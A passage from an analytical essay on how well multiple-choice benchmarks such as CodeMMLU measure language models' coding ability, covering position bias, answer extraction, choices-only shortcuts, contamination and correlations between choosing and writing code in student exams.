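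For the newest models, it's hard to tell an order effect from ordinary randomness. Ok and colleagues gave the MMLU questions to three OpenAI models from 2026, asking each question twice in the same order as well as in different orders. The same-order repeat shows how often answers change by chance, which would otherwise look like position bias. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answer 1.6% of the time when the order changed and 1.7% when it stayed the same. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 6.7% and 6.2%. Only GPT-6 Luna was clearly more sensitive to a new order, at 21.0% compared with 16.8%.

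*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found much the same on a law-school admission test. Shuffling the options changed 0.5% to 6.2% of leading models' answers and 25% to 30% of small models' answers, though the small models' changes helped about as often as they hurt.

None of this evidence is about code. The nearest comes from studies of models as judges, which show a model two pieces of code and ask which is better. In *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), Claude 3.7 consistently favoured the second response, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had the least bias. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) also found that judges were more accurate when the correct code came second. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reports that the accuracy of off-the-shelf models dropped by 8% to 24% when an answer had to be right in both orders to count. Those models were predicting which code developers would prefer,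 though, which is more a matter of taste.

These gaps look bigger than those on general exams. Ok and colleagues found that answers change mostly when a model gives its top two options similar probabilities, which is a plausible reason, since two programs that differ by a single comparison sign are likely to get similar probabilities. The small MMLU gaps of 2026 may therefore not carry over to code. To find out, someone would have to move the correct answers to different positions again on a question set like CodeMMLU's.

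Position bias is hardest to remove in base models, where the case for using multiple choice is strongest. The best remedy is to let the model reason before it answers, but a base model's answer is read from the probabilities it assigns to the option letters, without any reasoning beforehand.

### Scoring the letter or scoring the text

A tester can also show a base model only the question and measure the probability it assigns to each option's text as a continuation, instead of comparing letter probabilities. The option with the most probable text counts as the model's choice. Position bias can't affect that choice because the model never sees the options in a list.

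Raw probability favours short options, because every extra token lowers the probability of a text. The usual fix is to divide by length. Yu and colleagues use bits per byte, which is the number of bits of surprise in the text divided by its size in bytes. A lower value means a more expected text. Suppose one option is 10 bytes long and has 8 bits of surprise, while another is 40 bytes long and has 20 bits. The short option has the higher raw probability, but the long one has fewer bits per byte, at 0.5 against 0.8.

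The two methods also measure different things. To answer with a letter, the model has to compare all the options in front of it. Scoring the text measures how likely the model finds each option's code, which isn't the same as which option it would pick if it saw the alternatives. The conditions `m >= pass_mark` and `m > pass_mark` differ by one character, so their scores could be almost equal even though only one counts the passes correctly. Yu and colleagues give this as their reason for adding a multiple-choice test to their text-scoring one. However, a model can predict code well and still score badly on letters because it hasn't learned to answer with one.

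A third method, possible with post-trained models, is to let the model write a reply and then look for the answer in it. *Look at the Text* (2024) points out that earlier work on position bias had examined only the probability of the first token, and compares this with the written answers. The two can disagree. If a chat model is about to begin its reply with "The" or "Looking", the relative probabilities of A, B, C and D at that point are a poor guide to the letter it eventually gives. The paper's title describes instruction-tuned models as "more robust" at choosing answers "than you think".

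### 76 questions is not many

Moving keys and scoring text won't help if the test is too small. For an accuracy *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), treating the questions as a random sample of those somebody could have written. The 95% margin is about twice that. For three of CodeMMLU's sets, this gives:

| Set | Questions | Margin at a score of 50% | Margin after the correction for guessing | Range for a blind guesser |
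|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 76 | ±11.2 points | ±15.0 points | 15–35% |
| Completion | 163 | ±7.7 points | ±10.2 points | 18–32% |
| Execution prediction | 6,006 | ±1.3 points | ±1.7 points | 24–26% |

The correction stretches the scores, which also widens their margins of error. On the repair set, a model with no ability could score 34%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 61.8% and GPT-4o scored 59.2%, or 47 correct answers against 45. That difference of two questions is too small to show that either model is better at repairing code.

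When two runs use the same questions, a more sensitive comparison counts only the questions answered correctly in one run but not the other. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* makes this comparison on 77 questions. GPT-5's score dropped from 98.7% to 97.4% after shuffling, a difference of one question. That is too small to establish an order effect, but a test of this size can't rule out a real effect of a few points either.

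The same caution applies to the table of scores with the correct answer moved to each position. Its percentages fit 164 questions, one more than the stated size of the set. GPT-4o got 132 right when the correct answer was at A and 115 when it was at D. If the two runs were independent, that gap would be about 2.2 standard errors, but it is the largest of six possible comparisons between positions, so some of it may be chance. Chance can't explain the scores of CodeLlama-7B-Python, which got 148 right with the answer at B and none with it at A. Asking each question in four orders doesn't solve the sampling problem, because the test still covers only 163 questions.

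### When the program can't read the answer

Reading a model's answer from its letter probabilities always gives a letter, but a written reply may not give one. CodeMMLU checks written replies for simple text patterns, accepting a direct letter answer or a phrase like "answer is B". It counts any other reply as unanswered and gives it no credit.

If a fraction *r* of a model's replies are readable and a fraction *a* of those are correct, the model scores *r* × *a*. For example, a model scores 14% if only 20% of its replies are readable and 70% of those are correct. That is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and correcting for guessing would make it −14.7%.

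*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how often pattern matching fails to read models' multiple-choice replies. On MMLU, it failed on 94.1% of replies from the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM model and 0.1% from the largest Gemma-3 model. Larger models don't always have lower failure rates. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, pattern matching failed on 26.0% of replies from the one-billion-parameter Llama-3 model and 47.4% from the three-billion-parameter one. Differences this large can cause two models to be ranked in the wrong order.

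*ABCD* (2026) extracts answers with a main text pattern that worked on over 95% of replies for most models but only about 70–80% for two DeepSeek models, largely because of formatting problems such as missing spaces. It tries other patterns when the first fails, and picks a random answer if the model gives none. A model that never answers would therefore score about 25% on a four-option test, compared with zero under CodeMMLU's policy. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) uses a more forgiving method. It runs five patterns and then has a language model read the reply, with the language model's reading taking priority.

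### CodeMMLU's strange results

Several of CodeMMLU's published scores are hard to believe. In the summary table, GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 61.7% on syntactic knowledge, while GPT-4o scores 50.6%. GPT-4o mini scores 20.3% on the practical tasks, which is worse than random guessing. Many models also scored much lower when told to think step by step.

The GPT-3.5 result turns out to be arithmetic. Syntactic knowledge covers two subjects of very different sizes, and the detailed results give a separate score for each:

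| Model | Frameworks (740 questions) | Language syntax (6,220 questions) | Plain average | Average weighted by questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.9% | 38.5% | 61.7% | 43.4% |
| GPT-4o | 87.0% | 46.1% | 66.6% | 50.4% |

GPT-4o scores higher than GPT-3.5 on both subjects, whether the average is plain or weighted. But the summary table gives a plain average for GPT-3.5 and something close to a weighted average for GPT-4o. The same mismatch makes Claude 3 Sonnet (67.2%) look far better on syntax than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (52.8%).

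GPT-4o's row is also identical to the row for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which looks like a copying error. Both rows list 53.9% for the practical tasks. That figure matches the detailed Qwen results, but GPT-4o couldn't have reached it even with a perfect score on the completion questions.

Other results suggest that the scoring failed to read some replies. The base version of DeepSeek-Coder-33B scores 0.00% on the framework questions, though random guessing would have only about a one in 10⁹² chance of getting all 740 wrong. The same model scores 74.8% when the prompt includes a solved example. That example ends with "The answer is (D)", the format the scoring patterns match, so the model could probably already answer many of the questions but needed an example of how to present its answers.

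Claude 3 Sonnet scored 4.9% on the completion questions in the main results, but between 62.8% and 73.8% when Manh and colleagues moved the correct answer to each position in the same set. Weak ability and bad answer keys can't explain the gap, because the model and the problems were the same. The two experiments must have differed in how they prompted the model or read its replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better in the main results, scoring 76.8% there and no more than 54.9% with the correct answer at any fixed position, so replies that the scoring failed to read in the main run can't fully explain the discrepancies.

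### Does thinking step by step really hurt?

Manh and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prompting "consistently" lowers performance. They suggest that the extra reasoning distracts models on questions that mostly test knowledge. They also blame too much reasoning for the lower overall score of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, which got 43.9% against 49.1% for DeepSeek-V3. However, o3-mini, another reasoning model, had the best score, at 62.4%.

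Asking a model to reason before it answers may lower its scores somewhat. In some of the printed examples, such as the boxing question, GPT-4o's reasoning does lead it away from the option marked correct, and Li and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V4 did slightly worse on MMLU with thinking switched on. But the drops seem too large for this to be the whole explanation. GPT-4o falls from 87.0% to 37.1% on the web framework questions and from 71.0% to 30.0% on databases.

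With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo gets 85.7% on the framework questions, about a point better than without it, but only 0.8% on language syntax. That is about 49 of 6,220 questions, while random guessing would get about 1,555 right. The most likely cause is a failure in running the test or reading the replies. Longer replies can also state the final answer in more ways. One of GPT-4o's printed replies ends with "The correct answer is: (D)", and a strict version of the pattern could fail to match it because of the colon and brackets.

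The drop isn't consistent either. On the completion questions, the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-V2 Lite's score rises from 46.3% to 91.5% with step-by-step prompting. Reasoning ought to help most on these questions, since the model has to work out what four pieces of code do. The experiment is weak evidence that reasoning harms performance on coding questions. The evidence would be much stronger if Manh and colleagues had reported how many replies went unread under each prompt.

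### The case of GPT-4o mini

GPT-4o mini's 20.3% is the hardest result to interpret. The model scores 65.9% on completion, 39.5% on blank-filling and 46.1% on repair, but only 12.0% on execution prediction, where it has to predict whether a program will run normally, crash, fail to compile or hit a limit. Execution prediction makes up 72% of the practical questions, so it lowers the overall score. Counting the four tasks equally would give about 41%.

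The 12.0% score is far too low to be blind guessing on 6,006 questions. Bad answer keys alone can't explain it, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 57.8% against the same keys. Flawed questions might still lower every model's score. The published sample shows a program without its input or any time limit, so even an expert may not be able to tell whether a slow program would finish in time.

GPT-4o mini's score could be explained by replies the program couldn't read. If the model was as accurate as GPT-4o (51.3%) on the replies the program could read, then about 77% of its replies must have gone unread. That would be odd, because it scored 88.5% on the framework questions under the same reading rule. But the two tasks use different prompts, and a question about running code may invite a longer reply.

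A real failure of judgement is also possible. A model that called every program fine would score the share of programs that really were fine, which could be 12%.

The other models' results suggest a wider problem. Most models in the study scored below 8% on execution prediction, including Claude 3 Sonnet at 3.3%. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 52.1%, but Llama 3.3, its successor of the same size, scored 18.0%. When dozens of models from different companies score far below chance on the same questions, a shared fault in the set-up seems more likely than a shared inability, though the models could all have been choosing the same wrong option. Anyone with the saved replies could settle this by counting how many contain no readable letter, and which letters the rest contain.

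## Can a model pick the right option without solving the problem?

Even with correct answer keys, balanced positions and readable replies, a model can score points on questions it hasn't solved, because the options may contain clues about which one is right. Researchers look for such clues with a choices-only test, which shows the model the options without the question. For `longest_run`, the model would see only the four proposed edits. If the options contain no clues, choices-only accuracy should be close to the chance score of 25%.

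When the questions are hidden, position bias can push a model's score above 25% even if the options don't leak the answer. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested Llama 3.1 8B this way on a Ukrainian exam for judges, and it scored 29.2%. The model answered A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the questions. Its score was only half a point higher than its letter preferences alone would have earned.

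### Training a model on the options alone

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, went a step further. They took Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and trained it to pick the correct answer from the options without ever seeing a question. If a benchmark came with its own training questions, they used those. Otherwise they trained on half of the test and scored the model on the other half. The last column applies the correction for guessing:

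| Benchmark | Subject | Chance score | Options only | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | How everyday scenes continue | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | Common misconceptions | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions about images | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level subjects | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | 57 academic subjects | 25% | 39% | 19% |

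GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of the older benchmark HellaSwag, was made partly to remove this problem. Models that simply receive the options in a prompt do score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained model scored higher, with 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

Machine-written options seem to make it easier to pick the right answer without solving the problem. GPT-4 Turbo wrote most of the extra distractors in MMLU-Pro, whose corrected figure is almost twice MMLU's. The trained model scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU in which a language model wrote every question and option. This matters for code questions because language models write most of their distractors.

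These results show that the options contain information about which answer is correct, but not that ordinary models use it. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when given the options alone. Chandak and colleagues accept that a model that sees the whole question won't necessarily rely on the clues. Their results suggest only that the clues could raise a model's score.

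### Taking the options away

They propose answer matching as an alternative. The model writes its own answer to the question without seeing any options, and a second language model decides whether that answer means the same as a reference answer.

They tested this on difficult maths problems, where a program can check free answers reliably. They measured agreement with the program using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 when it compared the answers with a reference answer. DeepSeek-V3, which is almost 400 times larger, reached only 0.72 when it judged them without one. A multiple-choice version of the same problems scored 0.26, and 85% of its errors were cases where a model got credit even though its free answer was wrong.

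Answer matching suits some coding questions, such as what a program prints or what a database setting does. It doesn't work for a question like "which of these is true?", which has no definite answer without the options. It is also a poor way to mark a repair. `longest_run` had at least three good repairs, and a matcher given only one as a reference would have to determine whether the others behave the same way. Chandak and colleagues point out that checking an answer directly is sometimes easier than comparing it with a reference, and code with good unit tests is such a case.

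### Working out the missing question

A model that picks the right option without seeing the question may still be reasoning about the subject being tested. If the options are a styrofoam plate, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a reader might guess that the question is about recycling and choose the can. Another reader might choose it because it's the only drink, which requires no knowledge of recycling.

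Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) examined the written reasoning of language models in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. They gave 12 models a thousand questions from each of three general benchmarks, with and without the question text. All of the models beat chance when they saw only the options, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% this way on school science questions. Reasoning significantly improved scores in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was hidden, compared with 25 of 36 when it was visible.

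They then read 180 of the reasoning records from the science questions. The models sometimes used shallow tricks, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often they recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to reconstruct the question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it chose the right option and 9% of the time if it didn't. Shallow tricks were more common when the models chose wrongly.

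A model's written reasoning isn't a reliable record of how it reached its answer, though the reasoning in this study did pass some standard checks. For instance, when the researchers planted an obvious clue in the options, the models mentioned it. The written reasoning is therefore decent evidence that reconstruction happens, but weaker evidence of how often.

Another kind of experiment doesn't require reading the model's reasoning. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) built a contrast set, made of pairs of questions that share the same two options but have opposite answers. If the options are "the sun" and "the rain", the correct answer is "the sun" for one question and "the rain" for the other. A model that ignores the questions will choose the same option both times and get exactly half of them right.

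They searched 7,611 commonsense questions for suitable pairs and built a contrast set of 820 questions. Then they compared how 12 models ranked on the full collection and on the contrast set. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of models swap places, was 0.88 or 0.91, depending on the number of worked examples in the prompt. That means only about three or four of the 66 pairs swapped. If one model had owed its position to clues in the options, it should have fallen many places.

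This is good evidence for the ranking claim on those benchmarks but weaker evidence for the level claim, since clues could have raised all 12 scores by a similar amount. The models, which included Llama 2 and Falcon, were also from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are better at exploiting options.

### How BenchMarker separates the two

Balepur and colleagues built a tool, BenchMarker, that checks for reconstruction automatically. It gives the options to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and asks each to choose an answer and guess the original question. Another language model compares the guess with the real question. BenchMarker flags a shortcut only if the models both choose the correct answer and guess a question that doesn't match the real one.

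On TruthfulQA, the shortcut rate is 83% if every correct answer from the choices alone counts as a shortcut, but 6% if answers where the model successfully reconstructed the question don't count. The comparison step is sometimes wrong, however. On 271 questions, the best judge matched human labels 82% of the time, while a judge that never reported a shortcut would have matched them 64% of the time.

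Even the questions flagged for shortcuts distorted scores only a little. Ten models averaged 73% on them and 77% on the others, weighting every benchmark equally. Removing the flagged questions didn't change the models' ranking. Perhaps models mostly ignore the clues when they have a better basis for choosing an answer.

BenchMarker also checks for badly written questions, which turned out to be a bigger problem. The extra distractors in MMLU-Pro cut the models' average score from 79% on MMLU to 63%, partly because some correct answers are marked wrong. The share of questions flagged for implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share flagged for having more than one right answer rose from 10% to 22%. For example, one question asks how an element's atomic number changes, and the answer key is "zero", but a language model added "does not change" as a wrong answer.

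In programming, the distractor `pass_mark <= m` has the same flaw, because it is the correct answer with the two sides of the comparison swapped. Running the code can reveal that two options are equivalent, but it can't show that two sentences mean the same thing, so the knowledge questions in a coding benchmark are more vulnerable to this flaw than the code questions.

### What about code?

As of December 2026, no published study seems to report choices-only accuracy for a coding benchmark. Balepur and colleagues list coding among the areas they didn't explore. MMLU includes some computer science questions, but its 39% is an average over all 57 subjects.

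*Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to testing whether a model can pick the right option without solving the problem. It tested models on questions about long stretches of code, with and without the options. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 80.5% with options and 42.5% without. If each question had four options, blind guessing on the questions it couldn't otherwise answer would explain only about 14 points of the 38-point difference. The rest could come from clues in the options or from comparing the four answers against the code, which is a legitimate way to solve the problem. Only a test that shows the options but hides the code could separate these two explanations.

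A high choices-only score on code would also need careful interpretation. In a completion question, every option may be an entire function, and a model that sees four attempts at a binary search can tell what the question was. If it then finds the one attempt without a bug, it has understood some code, and BenchMarker's rule would rightly not flag this.

The rule is too lenient for debugging, though. An experienced programmer who saw the `longest_run` options without the function could pick `return max(best, run)` immediately. The variable names `best` and `run` suggest a search for the longest streak, and forgetting the final streak is a well-known mistake in such code. The programmer would have used real knowledge and guessed the question correctly, but wouldn't have traced a loop or located a fault. The score is still wrong if it is supposed to measure those skills.

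### Clues that code options might contain

The evidence for particular clues is uneven:

| Possible clue | Outside code | In code |
|---|---|---|
| The key has an unusual length | Measured | At least one benchmark controls for it |
| Telltale wording, names or comments | Measured for wording | Only plausible |
| Three options are edits of the fourth | Related "odd one out" clues measured | Only plausible |
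| A person wrote the key and a model wrote the rest | Suggestive results | Only plausible |
| The model remembers the key | Tested on one exam, with no effect found | Tested for whole benchmarks, not for keys |

Option length is the easiest clue to check. In *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026), the correct answer was the longest option in over 55% of questions. The word "always" appeared 49 times, only in wrong options, and "may" appeared 13 times, only in correct ones. Code has no obvious equivalent of "may", but a correct solution might be longer because it handles an empty list and the wrong options don't. A language model asked to write a wrong option with a particular mistake might also describe that mistake in a comment.

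Naming style could reveal the correct answer even when every option is sensible code. If a programmer wrote the correct answer to a CodeMMLU question with terse variable names, and a language model wrote the wrong options with descriptive ones, the model being tested could pick the correct answer without working out what the code does. The results on machine-written options in general benchmarks make this plausible, but nobody has measured it in CodeMMLU.

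#### Finding the original among its copies

CodeMMLU's blank-filling questions raise another possibility, because a language model made the distractors by altering the original line. Suppose the options are:

- A. `i <= n and a[i] > x`
- B. `i < n and a[i] > x`
- C. `i < n or a[i] > x`
- D. `i < n and a[i] >= x`

Three of the four options begin with `i < n`, three contain `and`, and three end with `> x`. Choosing the most common version of each part gives B, the line the other three came from. This requires no knowledge of the program or of programming.

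The trick fails if all the edits are in the same place. When the options differ only in using `>`, `>=`, `<` or `==`, each symbol appears once and there is no majority. The size of the problem therefore depends on how often the edits fall in different places, which anyone with the question set could count. A simple way to avoid the problem is to use the four combinations of `<` or `<=` with `>` or `>=` as the options. Each symbol then appears twice and no option looks like the original, but the question-writer has to check that the three options meant to be wrong really fail.

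### Remembering the key

The correct answers to CodeMMLU's code-completion questions are public HumanEval solutions, so a model may remember the right option. If two options work, as in the sample question about numbers that are close together, a model that remembers the solution could even pick the one marked correct.

Besides using the five-token test, Manh and colleagues checked for contamination by measuring perplexity, which should be low for text that a model has memorised. A perplexity of 16 means that the model is, on average, about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely ones. Mistral 7B had a perplexity of 16.3 on CodeMMLU, compared with 9.3 on CodeScope and 16.1 on CodeApex, another coding benchmark. Manh and colleagues describe a significant margin between CodeMMLU and other coding benchmarks, but for this model the margin over CodeApex is only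 0.2.

The bigger problem is that both checks give one figure for the whole benchmark, and that figure could barely change even if a model had memorized the correct answer to every completion question. New distractors also make the whole question look less familiar, even though the contrast between old and new code is what would help the model pick the right option.

A better test would be to rewrite the correct option so that it looks different but does the same thing, by renaming variables or rearranging the loop, and run the unit tests to confirm that it still works. If accuracy then falls, the model was probably recognising the text. A fair test would also rewrite the distractors, since the new correct option might otherwise stand out for another reason.

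Memory is only one possible explanation for success on a public test. Ovcharov hid one of the wrong options in the judges' exam and asked models to reproduce it, since its wording can't be worked out from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced it almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, which suggests that it had seen some of the exam. But with the question hidden, it was no better at choosing the key on those items than on the others. Having seen HumanEval keys might not help models choose them either, although those keys have been public for longer and programmers have copied them widely.

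### Rewriting the options

*SWE-QA* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents 9,072 questions about how parts of a software repository work together. Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, wrote the questions, the keys and the distractors. It then rewrote each key in the style of its distractors, which was meant to keep style from revealing the key.

This is a sensible precaution, but Elkoussy and Perez don't report a choices-only test, so we can't tell whether it worked. Rewriting a sentence can also change its meaning, and these answers are prose, so nobody can check them by running them. Elkoussy and Perez did look for wrong answer keys by finding questions where at least 11 of 12 models agreed on an option other than the key. They corrected 66 keys, and a spot check of ten corrections found no mistakes. This method can't find a wrong key when the models disagree about the right answer.

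Having one model write everything removes the contrast between human and machine text, but it might favour that model. Llama 3.2 3B scored about 66% on its own questions, placing fourth of 15 models and ahead of DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, which scored 61%. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that differences in model architecture may be responsible. It's at least as plausible that a model finds its own phrasing easier to follow, or agrees with its own mistakes. Ovcharov found weak evidence of such an advantage when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote new distractors for 113 legal questions. Its choices-only accuracy rose from 27.4% to 38.1%, though the sample was too small to rule out chance.

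Balancing length is more straightforward, and Yu and colleagues did it in Patch MCQ so that always choosing the longest option scores 25%. But a partial fix can leave much of the bias in place. *FormationEval* lengthened 136 distractors, and the correct option was still the longest in 43.2% of questions. The paper notes that choosing the longest option would fail more often than it succeeds, but the relevant comparison is random guessing, which would succeed only 25% of the time.

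They also argue that such clues help all models equally and so leave comparisons intact. The judges' exam is a counterexample.

### Filtering out the leaky questions

One remedy is to delete every question that a model can answer from the options alone. Ovcharov did this with 11,990 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried each question eight times, given only the options in shuffled order, and Ovcharov removed any question it got right at least five times. Haiku's choices-only accuracy on the remaining 8,128 questions was 20.4%, so they no longer appeared to be answerable from the options alone.

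Then other models took the same choices-only test:

| Model | Options only | After subtracting letter habits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | +26.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | +24.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | +10.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | +8.1 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.7% | −0.3 points |

Most of the other models Ovcharov tried scored close to chance. The filter had removed the questions that Haiku could answer blind, along with many that weaker models could. But the strongest models could still answer half of the remaining questions blind, so a benchmark filtered this way would give them an advantage over weaker models.

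Much of this advantage may be knowledge of the law, since a strong model can recognise which option states a real rule. The same would apply to code, where a strong model can recognise which of four programs works. Removing every question that a model can answer this way might also remove good tests of knowledge. Ovcharov recommends filtering the questions with several models from different companies and accepting a smaller test.

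Replacing the distractors didn't remove the clues either. On 197 questions, Ovcharov swapped the distractors for correct answers to other questions, so that every option was real law. Sonnet's choices-only accuracy dropped from 38.6% to 16.8%. That is below chance, so the options still contained a clue, which now led Sonnet away from the correct answer.

Some coding benchmarks filter for a related problem. *LongCodeBench* (2025) gives a language model a question and its options without the repository, and asks it whether an accurate answer requires detailed knowledge of that repository. Asking the model to choose an answer would be a more direct check, since it may judge that a question requires the code and still pick the correct option.

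### Options that mean nothing by themselves

LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss university law exams, passed the choices-only test without any filtering. Its options are references, such as "i and iii", to numbered statements in the question. GPT-5.6 scored 22.8% from the options alone and 80.8% with the question included.

Coding tests can also use options that reveal very little about the answer. A debugging question could ask for the number of the faulty line and offer four line numbers. CodeMMLU's execution questions offer labels such as "Runtime Error", so a model that hasn't seen the program could only guess the most common outcome.

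But a choices-only test can also miss clues because of how the question is formatted. If a tester moved four candidate patches into the question and offered "patch 1" to "patch 4" as the options, choices-only accuracy would drop to chance, because the model would see only those labels. In the full question, the patches would be just as long, and just as obviously copied from one another, as before. A fair test of that format would have to hide the buggy program and leave the patches visible.

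Contrast pairs are harder to answer without solving the problem, and they should be easy to make for code. For example, two questions about the `count_passes` function could offer the same two options, `m >= pass_mark` and `m > pass_mark`. One question asks for marks "at or above" the pass mark, and the other for marks strictly above it. The correct option is different each time, so a model that chooses by length, style or memory gets one right and one wrong. Unit tests can confirm both correct answers. A tester who gives credit only for getting both questions right would then know that the model had at least used the description.

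## Is choosing correct code the same skill as writing it?

A model that answers both questions in a contrast pair correctly might still be unable to write either condition itself. A multiple-choice score is evidence about writing code only if choosing and writing draw on much the same ability. Examiners of human programmers were already collecting data on this in the 1980s.

### Students and the 1988 exam

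Advanced Placement (AP) exams test American high-school students on college-level material. The 1988 AP Computer Science "A" exam had 35 multiple-choice questions, which a machine could mark, and three free-response problems, in which students wrote or designed programs on paper for human graders.

One sample multiple-choice question asks what a short Pascal program prints. The program sets `n` to 3 and passes it to a procedure under two names, and the procedure adds 1 to each. Both names refer to the same variable, so the answer is 5, though a careless reader might pick 4. A sample free-response problem asks for a program that evaluates expressions such as `10 + 2 * 3 - 4` from left to right, like a pocket calculator.

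Researchers at the Educational Testing Service (ETS) used factor analysis to check whether the two sections measured the same thing. This method tests whether a small number of hidden abilities, called factors, could explain the correlations between scores on different questions. If choosing and writing code were separate abilities, students' scores on the writing problems should correlate more strongly with each other than with their multiple-choice scores, and two factors should fit the data better than one.

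*Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Items* (Bennett, Rock and Wang, 1990) split its data randomly into two halves and found that a single factor fitted best in both. An earlier study of the 1988 exam, *The Relationship of Constrained Free-Response to Multiple-Choice and Open-Ended Items* (Bennett, Rock and colleagues, 1989), analysed samples of 314 and 300 students and estimated the correlation between the multiple-choice and free-response factors at 0.97 and 0.98.

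The students' actual marks can't have correlated that well, because the estimates include a correction for luck in the marks:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between students. The study's published figures imply reliabilities of about 0.86 for the multiple-choice section and 0.79 for the three writing problems, and an observed correlation of about 0.80 between them. Dividing 0.80 by √(0.86 × 0.79) corrects for the imperfect reliability of both sections and gives a correlation of 0.97. The two sections therefore ranked students similarly, and nearly all of the differences between the rankings seem to be due to chance.

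### Repairing a faulty program

The 1989 study also tested debugging. Before the exam, each student received a Pascal program that was supposed to move every element of an array along one place, with the last going to the front. The program compiled and ran but gave wrong results. Students had to repair it on paper by crossing out lines and inserting new ones, and an automated system graded the repairs. The program had one bug for one sample of students and three for the other.

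| Version | Students | Choosing and writing | Choosing and repairing | Writing and repairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bug | 314 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Three bugs | 300 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Repairing code looks like the same ability as choosing and writing correct code when there is one bug to fix, but looks partly separate when there are three. Bennett and colleagues suggest that this may be because students with three bugs had less time for each one, so the task may have measured speed as well as skill.

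The repair figures are much less certain than the others. The students worked on two faulty programs, but the researchers left one out because they doubted the reliability of the system that marked it. One program per student isn't enough to estimate the repair task's reliability, so they used the average reliability of the writing problems instead (0.56 in the first sample and 0.62 in the second). They acknowledge that if this is too low, the corrected correlations are too high. For instance, if the repair task had a reliability of 0.80, its corrected correlation with choosing would fall from 0.89 to about 0.74.

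### Why the two formats agreed so well

Students may often have to work out an answer before they can choose one. For example, the only dependable way to answer the question about `n` is to trace the program and then pick the option that matches the result. Bennett and colleagues think this was true of many of the exam's questions, including those that asked students to count how often a loop runs or to find a bug.

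They doubt that it explains everything, though. Some questions asked only for facts, such as what a compiler does. For others, the only efficient approach was to check each option in turn, which isn't how anyone writes a program. Writing a program also takes planning, which the multiple-choice section hardly tested. A correlation near 1 is still possible if students learn these things together. In the 1990 analysis, Bennett and colleagues point out that a year-long course gives students little opportunity to become much better at one skill than another.

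A later reanalysis of the AP exams in computer science and chemistry found that the multiple-choice and free-response sections mostly measured the same proficiency (Thissen, Wainer and Wang, 1993, *How Unidimensional Are Tests Comprising Both Multiple-Choice and Free-Response Items?*). But the free-response scores were slightly more closely related to each other than that shared proficiency could explain, so writing answers seems to involve a little skill that choosing them doesn't.

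The two sections in the ETS studies also asked about different problems, so the studies didn't compare the formats on identical content. Students worked on paper and couldn't run code, and the 1989 report leaves open whether the result would hold if they could. Despite these correlations, the report recommends keeping the writing problems in the exam, partly because being able to program is the goal of the course and teachers teach what the exam contains.

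### Two recent studies of people

Recent correlations are lower. In *Beyond the Traceback* (Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju, 2026), 103 people with Python experience answered eight multiple-choice questions on understanding code, reading error messages, locating faults and choosing repairs. Each person then had up to three attempts to fix one short buggy program so that it passed hidden tests. The correlation between multiple-choice score and success in fixing the program was 0.37.

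In *Automatically Generating Questions About Scratch Programs*, Obermüller and Fraser (2025) gave 34 ninth-graders in Germany ten questions about a half-finished boat-racing game in Scratch, a language in which programs consist of visual blocks. The students then had the rest of the lesson to add seven features to the game. The correlation between their answers and the number of tests their programs passed was 0.47. Only two of the ten questions were multiple choice, so this is mainly evidence that understanding code correlates with writing it well.

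These two figures are not corrected for luck, so they should not be compared directly with 0.97. It is better to compare them with single tasks on the AP exam. By the same calculation as before, one writing problem would have correlated at roughly 0.54 to 0.63 with a third of the multiple-choice section.

The recent studies were also run in ways that would lower a correlation. Moraru and colleagues recorded only success or failure on one bug, and the four bugs they used had success rates from 53% to 84%, so some participants got an easier one. In the Scratch study, nobody finished all seven features in the time available. Both estimates are also imprecise, with 95% ranges of about 0.19 to 0.52 for the Python study and 0.15 to 0.70 for the Scratch study. The estimates support a real link between answering questions and coding, but they can't show whether the two are nearly the same ability.

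### Why models could be different

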